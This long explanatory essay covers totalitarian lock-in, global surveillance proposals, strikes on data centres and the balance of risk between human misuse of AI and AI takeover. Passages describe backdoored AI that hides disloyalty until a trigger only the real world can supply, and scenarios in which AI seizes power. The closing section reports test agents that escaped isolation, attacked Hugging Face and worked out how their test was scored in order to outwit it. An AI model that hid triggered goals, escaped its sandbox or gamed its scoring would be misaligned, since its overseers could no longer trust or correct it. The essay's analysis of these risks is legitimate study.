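To last forever, a totalitarian regime would need to stop its subjects from building weapons of mass destruction, organising a rival power or escaping into space. Finnveden and colleagues argue that it could afford to assign an AI watcher to every person. In 2022, chips that could probably perform at least as many operations per second as a human brain rented for about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times the output of today's world economy. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of somewhere between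 6 and 300 per decade. The annual bill would fall to about $20 trillion after two decades at the slowest of those rates, or to about $2 trillion after one decade at the fastest. The regime might also need far less surveillance.

Natural disasters would be a minor threat to a totalitarian regime. Ord estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from natural causes at about one in 10,000 per century. A regime that faced only that risk would have a 99.9% chance of lasting a thousand years and a 37% chance of lasting a million. A regime run by machines might last longer. Asteroids and volcanoes threaten humanity mainly by filling the sky with dust that kills crops, which machines don't need, and machines could run on nuclear power.

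### Lock-in without a tyrant

Some of the mechanisms in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* do not require a dictator. Two countries could sign a treaty and build it into their automated armies, which would keep enforcing it even if both governments came to regret it. Religious believers could alter their own minds to make doubt much harder, and do the same to their children.

Other technologies would mainly help rulers. Accurate lie detection would be most useful against generals and ministers, whose disloyalty is otherwise hard to detect. A world government that faced no competition and used AI to preserve its constitution might keep that constitution for an extremely long time, whether or not it was good.

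A totalitarian order could become permanent gradually, without anyone choosing permanence at the start. Finnveden and colleagues point out that AI could speed up history so much that leaders would want greater stability just to live out their lives. They might first secure their government for a few decades, then for a few centuries, deciding along the way what to preserve.

Small yearly chances of lock-in add up over the centuries, just as small chances of attack do, so the world may well end up in a political order it cannot leave. That order could be a tyranny, but it could also be a democracy that had made itself secure against dictators.

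### Rulers who will not let go

Automation would remove the soldiers and officials who might rebel, but the rulers could still disagree with each other. A group that took over the world would have to agree on whose wishes to store in the machines. Each member would have reason to fear that the others were secretly changing the instructions to exclude him. Until they settled this, the regime would be as vulnerable to a coup as any other.

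A lone dictator would face a different problem in deciding whether to keep the power to change the machines' goals. If he kept it, the regime could change because he had a change of heart or because someone else took that power from him. If he gave it up, he would have to obey his own past orders. Finnveden and colleagues concede that perhaps almost nobody would want to build an institution whose goal they could not later change.

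He could avoid this by keeping control for life and arranging for the goals to become fixed at his death. That would limit the vulnerable period to a few decades. But he would have to rely on an arrangement he could never see in operation, and his closest associates would have strong reasons to sabotage it.

### Errors that every copy shares

Majority voting among copies of an AI system corrects mistakes that occur at random in individual copies. If training gave the original system a flaw, every copy would have it, and the majority would make the same mistake. The remedies for drift have the same weakness, since resetting a system to its original state only helps if that state was sound.

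Testing may not reveal the flaw, because a disloyal system could behave well until it saw a signal that its testers could not fake, such as the prime factors of an enormous number. Those factors are easy to check but practically impossible to find. Finnveden and colleagues hope that tools for reading a system's internal computations would expose such a plan. They think it more likely than not that a regime willing to devote enough resources could eventually build highly transparent AI, but they say they cannot rule out every source of drift.

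If alignment fails, there is good reason to doubt that a human tyrant's wishes would last, but little reason to expect that humanity would regain control. Finnveden and colleagues expect that a world full of capable but disloyal AI systems would probably end up ruled by those systems.

Centralisation also creates weaknesses. Finnveden and colleagues are unsure about cybersecurity in particular, because an attack that would do only local damage in a world of many states might cripple a worldwide system. There may also be dangers that nobody has thought of, which make permanence uncertain but can't be relied on to cause collapse. Suppose there is an even chance that one of these dangers exposes an otherwise secure regime to a 1% yearly risk of collapse. The regime would still have about a 50% chance of lasting a thousand years.

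### Colonists and descendants

Anyone who settled beyond the regime's reach could build a rival civilisation, so the regime would have to prevent unauthorised space travel or claim the available territory first. Its own colonies might also be too far apart to refer disputes to a single judge. Finnveden and colleagues think each colony could carry a perfect copy of the same values, and fixed rules for settling disagreements when colonies met.

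Competition might change the colonies anyway. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes an uncoordinated expansion in which settlers who devote everything to reproducing and claiming more space gradually outgrow those with any other goals. He thinks agriculture spread similarly. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people per acre, and larger groups tended to win fights over land. Assadi accepts that a world government could in principle prevent such competition. A totalitarian one would have to do so even though its orders would take years to reach the colonies.

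*Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?*, a forum post by an evolutionary psychologist, raises a biological objection. As long as people reproduce, natural selection will favour those who find ways around their oppressors. If an AI ruler's values are fixed, its subjects will eventually learn to exploit its weaknesses. If it can adapt, its goals will change too, so the original order will not last.

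However, a ruler can change its methods without changing its goals. One reply to the post points out that multicellular organisms have kept rebellious cells under control for hundreds of millions of years. Human evolution is also slow. A hundred generations take about 2,500 years, and an AI system could revise its methods many times in that period. Selection would favour resistance only if rebels had more surviving children than obedient people, and a regime that killed rebels or decided who could have children would select for obedience. The objection is stronger against a human dynasty, whose members would change over the generations.

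The psychologist also asks why a powerful AI would keep oppressing people when it could find more efficient ways to get what it wanted from them. If it had no other reason to keep them alive, they might go extinct. Drexler similarly feared that states would discard people they no longer needed.

Culture changes much faster than genes, often because of new technology. The printing press, for example, helped Protestantism spread. A regime could slow such changes by halting technological progress. It might not need to if machines did all its essential work, because it could then let its subjects believe what they liked.

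### Very long and forever

Finnveden and colleagues use "lock-in" to include cases in which the world's values stay fixed for millions of years and then change. No regime could literally last forever, because the universe will eventually run out of usable energy.

Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that a regime could last millions of years on Earth, because one that cared only about survival could stop nearly all change. Lasting billions of years would require space travel, which takes technological progress and might bring the regime into contact with aliens. Aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They regard a probability of at least 20% for this as fairly well supported.

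A world tyranny would not be an existential catastrophe if people could recover from it, even after a million years. Earth may remain habitable for about a thousand times that long. Caplan's 5% estimate therefore includes regimes that fall far short of an existential catastrophe.

A totalitarian regime that eventually collapsed could still have caused an existential catastrophe if it had lasted until recovery was impossible. For example, a government that halted technological progress for its own safety might never develop the means to leave Earth. The ageing Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable for complex life in one to two billion years. If the regime lasted until then, its subjects would die there.

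## Surveillance, world government and force as remedies

Some proposed protections against mass killing would require a government that could watch everyone and had no foreign rivals. Such a regime would be very hard to remove. The best-known argument for these protections is in Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis," which imagines a world where nuclear weapons are easy to make.

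### Bostrom's conditional argument

Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes that nearly everyone condemns, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation if they could.

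Bostrom doubts that anyone could change people's motives enough, and the "easy nukes" scenario shows why secrecy, restrictions on materials and threats of punishment could fail. The other two features would therefore have to change, so that police intercepted anyone who began preparing an attack and every country took part. If one misuse of biotechnology could kill billions, a country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else, even if it refused because its constitution protected privacy. He compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

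Global governance would also address dangers that surveillance alone cannot, such as a standoff in which two governments each gain by striking first. Bostrom notes that governments' control over their own populations may have helped them fight bloodier wars by letting them tax, conscript and spread propaganda more effectively.

The policing would have to be almost perfect. Suppose one in a million people worldwide, about 8,000 in all, each attempt an attack. Police who stopped 99.9% of them would miss about eight. Civilisation could survive that if each attacker destroyed one city. If any one of them could destroy the world, the police would need to stop about 99.991% of attempts to have an even chance of stopping them all.

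### The high-tech panopticon

To illustrate such policing, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive. If it detects something suspicious, an officer at a monitoring station watches the feed and may question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and human overseers watch the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of the ways a government could use the system.

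He calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global output. At that price, he thinks it might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime. He does not forecast when the cost will fall that far.

False alarms could be a bigger obstacle than money. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. To stay within that limit, the software could wrongly flag no more than one innocent person in 10,000. If it wrongly flagged one in a hundred, it would implicate 80 million.

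Such a system would take time to build, while a dangerous discovery might spread within days, so Bostrom considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it would be risky even if nobody intended to activate it. One safeguard would be to require the consent of several independent parties before the system could operate. He leaves open how likely this is to work.

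### What Bostrom endorses

An article in Nautilus interpreted Bostrom as arguing that universal, invasive surveillance is the only defence against a global catastrophe. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp call surveillance and preventive policing his "preferred solution". Bostrom told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

The paper supports his account. He endorses the conditional claim and says it provides a "pro tanto" reason for stronger policing and global governance, meaning one that other reasons might outweigh. Its weight depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. He declines to say whether these powers would be good on balance. As first steps he suggests narrower measures, such as tracking dangerous laboratory materials. He explores the freedom tag, imprisonment on suspicion, and a superpower that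 imposes protection on everyone else, but does not recommend them.

Bostrom also warns that despots could use surveillance to prevent rebellion, and that an intolerant majority could use it to control private life. He adds that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way to live. In a footnote, he considers a ruler whose AI police and robot workers leave him free to kill his own people. Bostrom thinks such a ruler would often have less reason to kill them, since the ruler could hold power without doing so and could afford to keep them all in comfort.

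Even so, the paper's short summary for policymakers states that a general defence "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". The summary includes none of the paper's warnings about despots.

### Caplan's warning and Huemer's dilemma

Caplan considered world government a greater danger than most of the threats it might prevent. In a passage from his 2008 chapter, quoted on Econlib, he feared that "overblown doomsday worries" would be used to justify uniting the world's countries and so lead to totalitarianism. He thought the history of totalitarianism showed that people underrate moderation and inaction. He argued that countries that did nothing about poverty in the twentieth century often grew rich gradually, while those that waged "total war" on it often starved.

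This is good advice if the worries are overblown, but Bostrom's argument concerns a world in which they are justified. A country can recover from decades of poverty more easily than from the destruction of its cities. Many precautions also do not involve world government. One reader replied to Caplan that asteroid watchers were asking only for a few tens of millions of dollars to buy telescopes, cameras and computers.

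In *The Case for Tyranny*, the libertarian philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) argues that technologies keep becoming more powerful and cheaper to use, and that people can use almost all of them to do harm. If this continues, he expects that one person will eventually be able to destroy everything, and that someone among eight billion people will want to.

Huemer doubts that governments can restrict the dangerous technologies, because people may not foresee which ones they are. He doubts defences for the same reason, and because destroying things is usually cheaper than protecting them. During the Cold War, he writes, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara told the Soviets that if they built a missile shield, the United States would build more missiles. That leaves constant monitoring of everyone, which Huemer says should apply especially to government officials. He lists "a better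 alternative" as a final option, but leaves it blank and asks readers to fill it in.

One reader objected that the state has been the best tool for destroying whole peoples. Huemer agreed but replied that this leaves open how to stop a dangerous individual. Others suggested changing human nature through genetic engineering or upbringing. Huemer answered that such changes could make mass murderers rare, but not rare enough, since some people still kill themselves even though evolution has shaped humans to survive and reproduce.

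The weak point in Huemer's argument is his projection. Tools can become more powerful without any of them letting one person kill everyone. That would take something that spreads by itself and nobody can contain. Monitoring would also help only if the police could arrive before the weapon was ready.

### Specific defences and fewer attackers

The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that dangerous inventions have antidotes. Cheap vaccines, better masks or engineered immunity could stop bioterrorism without surveillance. If every dangerous invention has an antidote, humanity should pursue many lines of research at once, and quickly, so that the antidote is more likely to arrive in time.

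Faster progress toward an antidote could reduce the risk a good deal. If attackers have a 2% chance of success each year until the antidote arrives, a five-year wait carries a total risk of 9.6%, and doubling the pace of progress reduces it to 4.9%. Making more discoveries at once may help less. Suppose 100 inventions remain to be discovered in random order, and one will be fatal unless its antidote arrives before it or with it. Humanity has a 50% chance of survival if the inventions arrive one at a time, and about 55% if they arrive ten at a time.

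Faster progress would also make the dangerous invention arrive sooner, and the essay concedes that research on cheaper vaccines might make germs easier to produce. Bostrom denies that protective technology is a complete answer, because destruction might remain easier than defence however far technology advances.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* also argues that a world surveillance state could cause the kind of disaster it was meant to prevent. Its author thinks at least 15% of people would strongly resent such a state. If it executed them all, the deaths would reach Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation. The 15% is a guess, and governments rarely kill everyone who resents them. A reader also objected that Bostrom never claimed to have a complete remedy, and the author admitted that some of the essay's language was sloppy. But states have come closer than lone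 killers to killing on this scale. The essay estimates that the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10% of the world's population.

Another proposal is to reduce the number of people who want to destroy the world. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism produces many of them. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. If he is right, an oppressive surveillance state would create some of the attackers it was meant to catch. However, his main illustration is fictional, and Aum Shinrikyo, RISE and Kaczynski all came from democracies. He does count totalitarian ideologies as well as regimes, so a cult like Aum is easier to fit into his account.

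*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want a global catastrophe. That is reassuring if a catastrophe would take thousands of attackers, but not if it would take only one. Bostrom therefore expects little from reducing the number of people who want a catastrophe.

Ćirković also proposes that researchers map possible technologies so that governments could identify the dangerous ones before anyone built them. This would partly answer Huemer's worry that nobody can foresee what to restrict, but the map could also help attackers find dangerous technologies.

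### Emergency powers

Cremer and Kemp accuse the most influential school of existential-risk research, which they call the "techno-utopian approach", of favouring dangerous remedies. It values a technologically advanced future so highly that almost any action to protect it could seem justified. They do not think most of its supporters intend this, but they fear that governments will exploit the idea, as Stalin exploited Marx's.

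Cremer and Kemp use the term "Stomp Reflex" for cases where a government responds to a threat by taking emergency powers, which then tend to become permanent. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The threat of nuclear war led it to give the president sole authority to order a nuclear launch. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where the executive used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. They say there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States.

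These examples show that governments abuse fear, but none of those governments needed a theory of existential risk to do so. The record of existing surveillance also provides little evidence about whether a system as intrusive as the freedom tag would work.

Cremer and Kemp would rather halt development of the most dangerous technologies and have ordinary citizens help decide which risks to take. They point to a 1976 convention against the hostile use of weather modification, which seems to have curtailed further research. But governments may have given up little, since weather modification had never proved very useful in war. A ban on something people could make in a garage would be much harder to enforce, and might require the surveillance that Cremer and Kemp want to avoid.

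### Weighing catastrophe against tyranny

The dispute is partly about how much a surveillance system would lower the probability of catastrophe and how much it would raise the probability of tyranny. This table uses invented numbers for one century and counts the two outcomes as equally bad.

| Risk of catastrophe without the system | Share of that risk removed | Catastrophe prevented | Tyranny created | Result |
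|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 8 points | 2 points | 6 points better |
| 1% | 80% | 0.8 points | 2 points | 1.2 points worse |
| 10% | 10% | 1 point | 2 points | 1 point worse |
| 10% | 80% | 8 points | 10 points | 2 points worse |

Waiting can change the result. Suppose the 10% risk consists of a 20% chance that someone discovers a terrible weapon and a 50% chance that it then causes a catastrophe. If governments build the system only after the discovery, they risk tyranny in only a fifth of cases. In the last row, this cuts the tyranny created from 10 points to 2. Even if the late start halves the protection to 4 points, the result is 2 points better than having no system. Under the same assumptions, waiting reduces the benefit in the first row from 6 points to 3.6. Bostrom suggests that a system built in a crisis might be more dangerous than one built calmly. If the crisis doubled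 the chance of tyranny in the last row, building the system late would be no better than having no system.

The outcomes may not be equally bad, either. Humanity could probably recover from many of the disasters that Bostrom counts as devastating. If only one in ten permanently ruined humanity's prospects, the system in the first row would prevent 0.8 points of existential catastrophe, less than the 2 points of tyranny it created. But if only one tyranny in ten was permanent, the system would create only 0.2 points of permanent tyranny and would again prevent more catastrophe than it caused.

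Caplan guesses that the chance of lasting world totalitarianism is 0.1% if the number of countries does not fall and 25% if only one remains. If unification caused the whole increase, then to offset it, unification would have to remove a risk of about 3% per century, over a thousand years, of something equally bad. This comparison is rough, and nobody has measured either risk.

### Air strikes on data centres

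Advanced AI should be easier to ban than easy nukes, because training it takes large data centres. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a 2023 TIME essay, Yudkowsky called for governments to shut down all large training runs, cap the computing power anyone may use for training, and track every graphics processor (the chips used for training) sold. He allowed no exceptions for militaries. If a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of these chips, he wrote, others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

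Yudkowsky also wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. Vice headlined its report *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. In a reply quoted in *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism*, Yudkowsky denied suggesting nuclear strikes. He said he meant that countries should be willing to destroy a data centre that might kill everyone on Earth, even if it belonged to a nuclear power.

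Readers of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* on the EA Forum disagreed about whether Yudkowsky's proposal was treaty enforcement. One called it an international treaty "with teeth". Another objected that it went much further, since Yudkowsky would also attack countries that had never signed. International law supports the second reader, because a treaty does not bind countries that stay out of it. The United Nations Security Council condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor, and scholars still dispute whether the attack slowed or hastened Iraq's pursuit of a bomb.

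On LessWrong, a reader of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* thought that how people judged its proposal depended on the size of the risk from AI. If the risk was about 1%, nearly everyone would call the proposal deranged, but if it was above 50%, "we all become Butlerian Jihadists", a reference to the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a strike has a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war that would kill five billion people, which amounts to 500 million expected deaths. If the strike has a 50% chance of preventing the data centre from causing extinction, it saves lives on average only if the chance of extinction without the strike is above 12.5%. If the strike has only a 10% chance of preventing it, because the country rebuilds underground, the threshold rises to 62.5%. Counting future generations would lower both thresholds.

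### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Yudkowsky opposes private violence against AI developers and defends force only when states use it to enforce an agreed rule. A government knows the rule in advance and can avoid a strike by not building the data centre. Someone who attacks a researcher gives no such warning and answers to nobody, and other researchers carry on the work.

Critics worry that some people will ignore the distinction. Semafor's *Altman links attack to ‘great anxiety’ over AI* (2026) reports that on 10 April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and threatening to burn down the company's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. Israel National News' *Assassination attempt targets Jewish OpenAI CEO* adds that investigators reportedly found a plan to kill Altman and a list of other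 senior figures in AI.

The suspect had written about human extinction. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports that he used the name "Butlerian Jihadist" on a chat server run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. In December he wrote there that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned. PauseAI condemned the attack and said he had posted 34 messages in about two years and had no other involvement with the group.

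Altman wrote after the attack that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives", according to Business Today's *Sam Altman shares family photo after Molotov attack*. He was referring to an "incendiary article" about himself, not warnings about extinction. In the same post he called fear of AI justified, and in 2023 he had signed a public statement that AI posed a risk of extinction.

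The case is some evidence that extinction warnings can shape a violent person's choice of target, but it cannot show that the accused man would have been peaceful without them. He has not been convicted, and ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that new details about his mental health emerged at a July court hearing.

A warning that reaches enough people will probably reach someone violent. If ten million people believe that AI may soon kill everyone, and one in a million would kill to prevent it, there are ten potential attackers. Calmer language might reduce that number, but silence would also deprive peaceful people of a warning that may be true. PauseAI argues that people with legitimate fears are more likely to act alone if they have no peaceful way to address them. Nobody has tested whether campaigning groups restrain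 more potential attackers than their warnings inspire.

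## Human misuse compared with AI takeover

Yudkowsky wants to halt AI development because he expects AI systems to take over. Someone who mainly fears dictators might care more about preventing the president from controlling a robot army. Work on one danger does not always reduce the other, so it matters which gets priority. That depends on how likely each is, how bad it would be and how many people already work on it. An unlikely danger may still deserve extra effort if almost everyone has ignored it.

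### What AI safety researchers expected in 2020

For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 AI safety or governance researchers in August 2020, and 75 (56%) replied. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other".

In three of the scenarios, people lose power to AI systems. One hostile system might quickly dominate the world, or many systems might have learned to seek influence. AI systems might also pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people really want, until people permanently lose some of their influence over the future. In the other two scenarios, people do the damage on purpose, either in a war that would not have been catastrophic without AI or through some other misuse.

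The median answers for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the averages were between 15% and 18%. The averages for the three AI scenarios add up to about half of the total, and those for the two human scenarios add up to about a third. But these shares partly reflect the number of scenarios of each kind on the list. Someone with no opinion who spread the probability evenly over all six options would give each about 17% and produce similar totals.

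The researchers' views differed in ways that largely offset one another. 96% of them gave at least one scenario a probability of 10% or less, but every scenario got 70% or more from at least one researcher. Their median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

The survey has other problems as a guide to the present. It is six years old, and its respondents had already chosen to work on AI risk. It also defined a catastrophe "due to AI" very broadly. One reader pointed out that the definition would include a nuclear war unrelated to AI if a well-behaved AI system could have prevented it. Clarke and colleagues had intended this, but agreed that respondents might not have understood it.

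### What AI researchers in general worry about

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed a much wider group since 2016. It collected answers for the latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less.

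The survey asked researchers how much concern various scenarios for the next thirty years deserved. The table gives the share who answered "substantial" or "extreme".

| Scenario | Share |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 83% |
| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 77% |
| Dangerous groups get powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 69–72% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population | 69–72% |
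| A powerful AI system has badly set goals | 46% |

The result for authoritarian rulers was already 73% in 2023, according to *Researchers Weigh in on AI Concerns*, a page from the advocacy group America's New Majority Project.

Far more researchers are worried about what people will do with AI than about what AI will do by itself. But the survey asked about concern, which mixes likelihood with severity, and neither scenario about human misuse has to be an existential catastrophe. Rulers in some countries already use AI to control their populations, so a researcher could be extremely concerned about that without expecting a permanent world tyranny. The scenario with badly set goals has not happened on a large scale, and researchers who doubt it will happen have little reason to worry about it.

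AI Impacts also asks about the worst outcomes directly, but that question does not separate human misuse from AI takeover. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the 2023 question, in which AI Impacts asked for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the average was 16.2%. In the 2024 round the median rose to 10% and the average to 18.3%. Both an engineered plague and a machine that killed everyone would count. It is unclear whether rule by a human dictator would, since a member of the species would still hold power.

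Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in 2023 and regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey did not specify how extinction would happen. Grace replied that it is still worth knowing whether most AI researchers take the risk seriously. Both have a point, but van Erven's objection matters more for comparing causes of extinction.

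In 2023 AI Impacts gave some randomly chosen respondents a version of the question that named a cause, asking how likely "human inability to control" advanced AI was to lead to the same outcomes. Their median answer was 10%, twice the median for the general question, although losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause such a catastrophe. If naming a cause can double the answer, these surveys cannot show whether misuse is somewhat more or less likely than takeover.

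### Estimates for particular dangers

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in ten from unaligned AI and one in thirty from engineered pandemics. These figures are a poor comparison of AI takeover with AI-enabled mass killing, because the pandemic figure includes laboratory accidents and does not assume that an attacker has help from AI. Ord gave no separate figure for dystopia, so his estimates cannot be used to compare takeover with tyranny. Caplan's 5% estimate for a lasting totalitarian world government covers a thousand years and all such regimes, with or without AI.

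*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a newer study by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), asked 272 experts about smaller disasters that could come much sooner. It covered 24 overlapping risks in several rounds, and the experts could revise their answers after seeing other people's reasoning. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*, they put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities, 21% from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, and 18% from the concentration of power.

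A catastrophe in this study means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or something comparable. Several hurricanes have cost that much, so these estimates do not conflict with Ord's much lower ones. The top category, dangerous capabilities, also combines human misuse and AI takeover. According to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), such capabilities could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or the centralising of power. The researchers warn against adding the percentages together.

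Forecasts about tyranny mostly concern single countries. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave a roughly 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress was rapid. That would be a disaster for their people, but many countries have become authoritarian and later recovered.

People also disagree about AI takeover itself. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). His estimate leaves out a tyranny that keeps its subjects alive. Among these surveys, only the one by Clarke and colleagues asked the same people to assess both dangers as existential catastrophes. Respondents had to assume that a catastrophe had happened,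 so their answers can be used to compare the two dangers but not to estimate how likely either is.

### Whether a human ruler would be worse

Tom Davidson, lead author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, is not sure that people should prefer a human dictator to a machine with goals of its own, though most probably would. His *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, a set of rough notes posted online in 2025, begins by comparing an ordinary person with an ordinary AI system. Developers train AI systems to be honest, patient and helpful, and Davidson thought current models already behaved better in these respects than people usually do. People evolved in conditions that often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and they still sometimes profit from both.

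Davidson then asked what a takeover would reveal about whoever carried it out, since neither an ordinary person nor an ordinary AI system would take over the world. If an AI system seized power, its training must have failed badly, at least in teaching it not to deceive people or break the law. But the training might still have given it some wish for people to do well. A human who seized absolute power would probably be unusually ruthless and vain.

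This argument depends on AI training failing only in part. A system that deceived its makers for years may have learned to seem kind because they rewarded it for that. If so, its kindness in conversation reveals little about what it would do with absolute power. Its goals might not include human welfare, like those of Bostrom's hypothetical machine that turns the solar system into a computer.

A human ruler, on the other hand, would likely keep some human values however bad he was. He would probably want friends, admirers or children, and enjoy things other people can recognise as worth enjoying. With the resources of a whole planet, he could make everyone comfortable while giving up almost nothing, so even slight goodwill might be enough. He would also be mortal and might quarrel with his associates, so humanity would have some chance of recovery unless he handed enforcement over to machines.

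But people also hate each other, and dictators have built camps to make their victims suffer. A machine that killed everyone because they were in its way would have no reason to make them suffer first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that extinction is worth 0 and the best possible future 100. A human ruler has a 90% chance of producing a poor future worth 20 and a 10% chance of producing one so cruel that it is worth −100, for an average of 8. An AI takeover has a 90% chance of causing extinction and a 10% chance of producing a future worth 40, for an average of 4. The human ruler is then better on average, but if the chance of extreme cruelty is 20% instead of 10%, the human average falls to −4 and the AI takeover is better.

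So the comparison may depend on the least likely outcomes, about which there is the least evidence. It also depends on the ruler, since Davidson's argument is more convincing about a sadist than about an idealist who seizes power because he fears what others would do with it.

### Which danger gets less attention

Clarke and colleagues noticed that researchers had studied the scenario of a single hostile superintelligence far more than the others, although their survey respondents did not consider it more likely. More people have since addressed the concentration of power. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Concentration of power was among their most frequent concerns, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable systems for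 internal use.

AI companies have a commercial reason to work on some kinds of misalignment, because customers do not want a product that ignores instructions. Governments already pay police and health agencies to prevent terrorism and epidemics. But a company's leaders have much less reason to fund research into how to stop themselves from seizing power, and a head of state has little reason to fund checks on their own office. Coups by the people in charge of AI therefore look like the most neglected of these dangers, even if they are not the most likely. This conclusion is based on incentives, not on a count of researchers or money.

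### What obedience changes

Making AI more obedient makes AI takeover less likely, but it also gives a would-be dictator a more reliable tool. The table uses invented numbers to show how the two effects might combine, on the assumption that every attempt to seize power with AI succeeds. If the AI obeys, the leader who made the attempt takes power. Otherwise, the AI does. A disobedient AI also has a 10% chance of taking over when no leader makes an attempt.

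| Chance that the AI obeys | Chance that a leader tries | Human takeover | AI takeover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 9.5% | 14.5% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% | 1.9% | 10.9% |
| 90% | 20% | 18% | 2.8% | 20.8% |
| 90%, but it refuses four coup orders in five | 20% | 3.6% | 2.8% | 6.4% |

In the second row, making AI more obedient nearly doubles the risk of human takeover but still reduces the total risk. In the third, more leaders are willing to attempt a takeover because they trust the AI, and the total risk ends up higher than at the start. The last row shows why it matters whom an AI system obeys and in which requests. A system that does what its users want except when they try to seize power would reduce the risks of both human and AI takeover, as long as the leader could not retrain it.

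A misaligned AI system might also prefer to work through a human coup. It would not have to defeat an army if it could persuade a general to put it in charge of one. If the AI adviser in Davidson and colleagues' story about Dr Reeves had goals of its own, his coup would be the first stage of an AI takeover, without his realizing it. Forecasters who attribute each catastrophe to either people or machines have to choose one for such a case, and two who agreed on everything that would happen might still choose differently.

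### The attack on Hugging Face

Some people think the comparison is unnecessary because AI has no motives, so it can do deliberate harm only when a person uses it for that. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract arguments about AI from the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Six of the optimistic arguments support this view by holding that AI lacks the drives that would make it dangerous, because people design it and it did not evolve. Fourteen arguments on the other side relied on a misaligned superintelligence whose goals have no place for humans.

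The two sides seldom disagreed about values, which accounted for only 11% of the basic disagreements about existential risk. About two-thirds were about causes and forecasts. These figures come from guests on one podcast, who do not represent all experts. But if the dispute is largely about how AI systems will behave, observing those systems should help settle it.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The researchers running the test did not know about it, according to insider.gr's *Bloomberg*. OpenAI invited the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises their findings: about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files,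 and around 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and then outwit it.

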